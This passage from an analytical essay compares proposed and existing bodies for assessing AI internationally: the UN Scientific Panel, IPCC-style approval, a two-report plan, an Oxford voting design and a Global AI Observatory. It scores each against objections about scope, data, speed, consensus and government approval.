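Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and Oweke describes them lobbying governments at one another's expense. The negotiators therefore limited the UN to administrative and logistical support. They assigned even that to a working group of many agencies rather than to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone.

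The panel therefore has more freedom than the IPCC's authors have ever had, but no government is committed to its findings. Governments could discuss its first report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, but they had no text to approve. A government that disliked a finding could ignore it, whereas at an IPCC session it would have had to get the finding changed, accept it or record its dissent.

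### The vote and the American position

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025 but held a vote on the appointment of its members in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour, including China, Russia and the United States' European allies. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

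Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the Panel "a significant overreach" and argued that the UN had neither the mandate nor the competence to dictate how AI is governed. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

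The Panel has no power to regulate, and its mandate forbids it to recommend policy. But the objection has some basis, because the Panel reports to a forum on AI governance, and a government that opposes international rules has reason to distrust the first step towards them. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, formerly of the University of Colorado, took their seats despite the vote.

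The United States' treatment of the IPCC suggests that the Panel's lack of a link to governments does not explain the American vote. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials from attending an IPCC plenary in China, and NASA ended its support for the staff of Working Group III. On 7 January 2026, about five weeks before the vote on the Panel, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and IPBES, the biodiversity platform. Governments approve the summaries of both. Every member of the UN or the WMO is a member of the IPCC, so in practice withdrawal means that the United States stops attending and paying.

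The United States could contest every line of an IPCC summary and still decided to leave the panel, so the same right is unlikely to persuade it to join a similar body for AI. This is a serious obstacle, because American institutions produced more than half of the notable models of 2025. Other governments could approve an AI summary without the United States, but their approval would not bind the country whose companies the summary mostly described.

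Past American approval gives the IPCC's summaries one advantage in this situation, because it would still be on record if a later administration returned to the IPCC. American delegates took part in approving the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023. The same administration would have no similar record on AI, since no earlier American government would have accepted any of the UN Panel's findings.

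## Assessment designs that depart from the IPCC

A panel on AI could give governments a role without letting them approve every line, as two older bodies do. At IPBES, the biodiversity platform, governments approve the summaries, but usually in less detail than at the IPCC. At the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), established in 1955, governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve the text. The General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports. Pouget and colleagues, who compared these bodies for the Carnegie Endowment, think UNSCEAR's limited role for governments would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable, only 31 countries have seats, and the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

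The UN Panel gives governments even less say. They appoint its members but have no formal part in its reports. Velasco and colleagues defend this independence partly by pointing to UNSCEAR, which only assesses radiation, leaves others to set standards, and has kept its scientific authority for nearly 70 years. Lucia Velasco is head of AI policy at a UN office, so she has some stake in the Panel. UNSCEAR's record supports a narrower conclusion, that assessors should stay apart from regulators. Governments can still comment on drafts, as they do at UNSCEAR. Keeping governments out of the reports also does not make the reports apolitical. Salvaggio argues that the Panel's attempt to be neutral was itself political, because its agreed definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems.

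### A slow report and a fast one

In August 2024, a year before the UN Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues recommended splitting the work between two institutions. Their plan came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held that July.

Under one proposed design, the UN would publish a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years. Governments would negotiate its scope and work on the text with scientists, much as they do at the IPCC. Separate working groups would cover different subjects, so that countries with little AI industry would also find the report useful. Independent academics at another organisation would report at least once a year, solely on the risks of advanced AI. They would control the findings, though governments might endorse the list of questions.

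Pouget and colleagues doubt that one body could do both jobs, because the qualities people want in an assessment conflict. Drafting with officials makes governments more willing to accept the findings, but it takes years and lets officials soften whatever is uncertain. Scientists working alone can be faster and more frank, but they are easier to ignore. A single body trying to satisfy both groups would probably be too slow for the scientists and too independent for the governments.

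This is a good argument against a single process, but a weaker one against a single organisation, which could run two processes under different rules. Pouget and colleagues reply that the UN would spread its resources too thinly and lacks staff with the technical knowledge that Britain's AI Safety Institute brought to the first International AI Safety Report. They also fear that the political report would compromise the independence of the scientific one. They concede that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

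The hardest practical question was who would host the independent report. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates:

| Host | Competent | Independent | Robust to political disputes | Globally inclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

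The OECD has long experience with yearly expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich countries and don't include China. The International Science Council, which coordinates scientific bodies around the world, often gets its funding project by project. The "strong" rating for the safety institutes' resistance to politics has held up worst. In 2025 the United States, under a new administration, and Britain both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

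Two institutions could also contradict each other, and a government that disliked a finding could then quote the other report. To limit this, Pouget and colleagues suggest that the UN formally request the independent report each year and that the two bodies exchange observers and share some experts. They advise against closer ties because the independent report would be delayed too if it had to wait for the UN's, and some governments would feel excluded if the UN relied on the independent report alone. They also point out that a good report can influence the UN without a formal link, as the Stern Review of the economics of climate change did after the British government published it in 2006.

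Governments have adopted only half of the plan. The International AI Safety Report still appears every year and closely resembles the independent report in the plan. The UN also chose an annual report by independent experts, so there are now two fast reports and no slow one that governments help to write. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. That should help with coordination, but agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than if different people led them.

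### Voting instead of consensus

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to give both jobs to one body. Robert Trager had been a core contributor to the two-report plan. The three wrote in April 2025, while governments were negotiating the UN Panel, and proposed changes to the draft resolution.

Their panel would have three levels:

- **A council of 40 states**, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. By convention it would include the leading AI countries.
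- **A committee of 15 to 20 experts** with no current ties to industry or government, which would write the annual report.
- **Four working groups** of 15 to 20 outside experts each, on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals.

Each working group would publish a report, an update six months later, and shorter reports on urgent subjects. The expert committee would combine these into an annual report in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Separate councils for industry and for civil society would meet the committee at least three times a year, and each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry.

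The main departure from the IPCC is how governments would make decisions. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council (27 of 40 states) voted to change it. A state that disagreed with a sentence could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus and, if that failed, by the same two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that countries attach to treaties, and note that the General Assembly also requires two-thirds for its most important decisions.

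Under these rules no single government could block a sentence about its own companies, as the United States or China could under consensus. But 14 states acting together could withhold approval from the whole report. The experts would also lack the IPCC authors' right to refuse a change that contradicts their chapter, so 27 governments could outvote them on a question of fact. Morse and colleagues presumably expect this to be rare, since two-thirds of a varied council would have to want the same change.

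Voting also leaves outvoted governments free to ignore the result. Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agricultural research that involved over 400 experts and ended in 2008. Its reports criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia, all large food exporters, rejected the final assessment. An AI report might do no better if the United States recorded its dissent in a footnote on every page about American developers.

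Morse and colleagues handle disagreement among scientists more convincingly. They want the working groups and the committee to include "all credible positions" on a question, which shows readers how uncertain the answer is and saves the authors from arguing until they find a compromise. Somebody still has to decide which positions are credible, but that is easier than deciding which one is right. Their timetable requires eight working-group documents and a report every year, which leaves little room for the IPCC's rounds of outside review.

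In the end governments chose 40 individual experts and no council of states.

### An observatory for data and incidents

The Global AI Observatory that the Carnegie Council (unconnected with the Carnegie Endowment) proposed would produce evidence as well as review it. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, present the body as something countries could agree on at once, and as a necessary condition for more serious regulation later. In an article for the magazine *Noema*, Mulgan and Siddarth set out six tasks for the Observatory:

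- keep a global database of AI incidents, in a standard format
- keep a registry of the most important AI systems
- gather basic facts, such as spending and uses
- run working groups on fields such as jobs, education and health care
- offer governments policy options and model laws
- publish an annual report, with predictions and scenarios for the next few years

The database and the registry would be worth more together than apart, because a count of harms means little without a measure of use. Mulgan and Siddarth would choose systems for the registry partly by how many hours people spend with them. If the registry also published those hours, anyone could work out a rate:

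incident rate = reported incidents ÷ hours of use

If reports of a harm doubled in a year while hours of use tripled, reports per hour of use would fall by a third. Researchers have no such rate for harmful conversations with chatbots. A rate like this would still be misleading if people became more likely to report the harm.

Existing incident databases, including one at the OECD, hold hundreds of reported problems but "undoubtedly just scratch the surface", according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*. Whether an official system captured more would depend on its rules. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven choices its designers have to make, starting with its purpose and who must submit reports. They count as incidents both events that caused harm and events that could have. That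 definition would bring in far more cases, but companies would have to report near misses that outsiders would not otherwise hear of, and few would do so unless a law required it.

Mulgan and Siddarth are less definite about who would run the Observatory. Scientists would do most of the work, partly for governments, and the Observatory would have formal links with bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. They expect it to earn its legitimacy mainly through the quality of its work. The Carnegie Council (2023) suggested in a separate article that an existing neutral organisation could run it, because a new global body would take time to create.

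This design is less restrained about policy than the IPCC's. Mulgan and Siddarth want the Observatory to concentrate on facts and leave prescription to governments, but drafting model laws comes close to prescribing. It would be safer to give that task to another body, because companies have a reason to send fewer incident reports if they expect the reports to be used to argue for new laws.

### The case against any panel

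Some critics reject the whole idea of an "IPCC for AI". After the Bletchley summit, Fox News published an opinion article attacking Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt's proposal for one. One of its objections is the "knowledge problem", an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 Hayek pointed out that nobody holds all the facts on which an economy depends. Each buyer and seller knows a little, and prices combine what they know. According to the article, knowledge about AI is likewise scattered among engineers, users and entrepreneurs, and no small group could "comprehend, prioritize and plan around" it. The article concludes that markets will handle AI better than expert panels or planners.

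Hayek's argument was about planning, which a panel that reviews evidence does not do. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted their panel to collect data and give early warning, and the Carnegie version of the proposal ruled out regulatory power. Prices also convey some of the relevant knowledge poorly. When a chatbot helps to write a fraud, the victim did not buy the chatbot, so the loss does not affect what the developer can charge. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold some of what they know.

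The objection is more convincing against a panel of 40 people who have to judge how AI will affect every trade and country. Mulgan and Siddarth's answer is to gather contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, which they consider essential for following a field that changes so fast.

*Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier 2024) uses car safety in the United States to show how research can improve rules. Insurers and state and local governments collect accident reports and pass them to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and a federal agency, which use them to design crash tests. Fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the institute's tests. The example also shows that a small group can make good use of scattered knowledge if someone collects it first. But insurers founded the institute because they expected safer cars to mean fewer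 claims, so defenders of markets can claim some of the credit. Insurers also founded it only after the dangers of cars had become obvious.

The Fox News article also questions whether the European Union or China would treat American companies impartially, and lists European fines on Amazon, Google and Meta, some of them for billions of dollars. This is a reasonable worry about Morse and colleagues' council, where governments could vote on the text, but a weaker objection to the UN Panel, because governments have no vote on its findings. The article also accuses the IPCC of sensationalising climate science in its summaries, but the evidence about the IPCC's projections mostly suggests that they are too cautious.

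### Joint research

Other critics think the shortage of research matters more than the shortage of reviews. Kevin Frazier, an American law professor, argues for research over hasty regulation and does not oppose assessment, though his paper's title makes it easy to group him with these critics. He wants a cycle in which research on risks leads to rules, and the rules fund research on the remaining questions. He thinks only an international body could bring together enough data, computing power and experts, all of which are scarce outside companies.

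One of the two models Frazier considers is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where some 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries work. He thinks CERN succeeded because eleven countries with similar values agreed on a clear purpose and banned military work, and several of them later closed their own laboratories to concentrate on it. He doubts that governments would do the same for AI, which has obvious military and commercial value. He cites American efforts to keep advanced chips from China and points out that even allies guard their research from each other.

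Frazier considers an IPCC for AI more feasible, since it needs less money and suits a field whose researchers are spread around the world. He would keep governments involved, because he thinks they are more likely to act on research they have taken part in. But he would not copy the IPCC's funding model. About 25 countries fund it voluntarily, and when the United States stopped paying in 2017, the IPCC lost about $2 million, nearly half of its annual operating costs. Its unpaid authors have described the work as "intense, stressful, and unsustainable", even with six or seven years between reports. A panel on AI would need its experts more often, and they have better-paid offers, so Frazier thinks it would have to invest in recruiting and keeping them.

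This design solves the political problem better than the scientific one. If too few people study the risks of AI, a body that reviews their work does not add to it, although it could show funders where the gaps are. Frazier calls for a new body that borrows from both models, but he does not settle which experiments it would run.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage outlines a "CERN for AI" in which a growing coalition of companies and countries would build secure chips and data centres together, speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for developing AI well beyond human intelligence. He offers it as one scenario, to encourage discussion, and does not fully defend it. The project's researchers could study the most advanced models from the inside, which no review panel can do. But they would be judging systems their own coalition had built, and countries outside the coalition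 would want someone else to check. A joint laboratory would therefore need independent assessment at least as much as private developers do.

### Scores for each design

The table scores the three proposals and the two existing bodies against the objections. "Strong" means that a design largely answers the objection, and "weak" means that it hardly does. The last row instead scores how committed governments would be to the findings. The comparison unfairly favors the proposals, because nobody has tried them.

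| Objection | Two-report plan | Oxford proposal (2025) | Global AI Observatory | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Theory | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Data | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Speed | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Consensus | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
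| Government approval | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The two-report plan handles scope best because governments would choose the subjects of its broad report while the narrow one covered only advanced AI. The Oxford proposal's working groups would keep unlike subjects apart, but the committee would still have to weigh them against each other in one annual report. The Observatory has a rule for choosing which systems to register, but its other tasks cover almost everything. The International AI Safety Report is coherent because it leaves out older systems already in wide use and most of the benefits people hope for from AI. The UN Panel covers seven domains and has not explained how it chose or ranked the risks within them. Broader assessments take longer, which is why the two-report plan makes its broad report the slower one.

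None of these designs supplies a theory of what future AI systems will do. The Observatory would help a little, because years of incident records would let modellers check their forecasts of common harms. Under the two-report plan, academics writing the independent report could describe possible futures without governments editing them, but they would have no better basis for their forecasts. The Oxford proposal asks a working group to define risk and suggest thresholds, which would give experts a common vocabulary but no predictions. The two existing bodies can report trends and test results, but neither can predict when a trend will stop.

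The Observatory is the only design whose main job is to collect evidence, and its score is based on the assumption that governments would make companies report. Pouget and colleagues propose that trusted intermediaries, such as safety institutes, anonymise company data and pass it on, but companies could decline to share it. The Oxford proposal relies on regular meetings with industry and on the few industry experts in each working group. The International AI Safety Report draws on published sources, and the UN Panel mostly has to use what developers disclose. Bodies with better access tend to be less independent, since companies are more open with bodies that include their own people. Compulsory reporting avoids this problem, but governments would have to pass laws, which is harder than agreeing to receive a report.

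The objection that the IPCC model is too slow for AI is the easiest to answer, because four of the five designs do well on speed. The Oxford working groups would report every six months, and the Observatory could record an incident within days. The International AI Safety Report published two updates between its annual editions, and the UN Panel has thematic briefs. In the two-report plan, only one of the reports would keep pace with AI. Faster reporting means less review and less government involvement. IPCC rules give governments at least eight weeks to comment on a draft, which would take up nearly a third of the Oxford proposal's six-month cycle.

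**Consensus.** The Oxford proposal handles disagreement best, because its reports would set out every credible position and governments could add their dissent. Under the two-report plan, the academics could report disagreements freely, but negotiation would push the UN report towards wording that everyone could accept. The Observatory could avoid many disputes by counting incidents, but would face them again when it published predictions. The interim International AI Safety Report printed a dissent, although its chair had full control of the text. The UN Panel has recorded no disagreement among its own members. None of the five would try to form a consensus among researchers at large, which Rishi Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to do. Designs that show dissent do worse in the last row of the table, because a report full of dissenting footnotes gives negotiators less common ground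 to cite.

**Government approval.** The two-report plan does well on this criterion because governments would help write the UN report and approve its findings, but approval would make the report too slow to describe current AI agents. In the Oxford proposal, 40 states would approve the report on behalf of the UN's 193 members, and states that lost a vote would not have committed themselves to anything. The Observatory would serve governments without asking them to endorse its findings. Countries nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but its experts decide what it contains. The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's members but has no vote on what they write.
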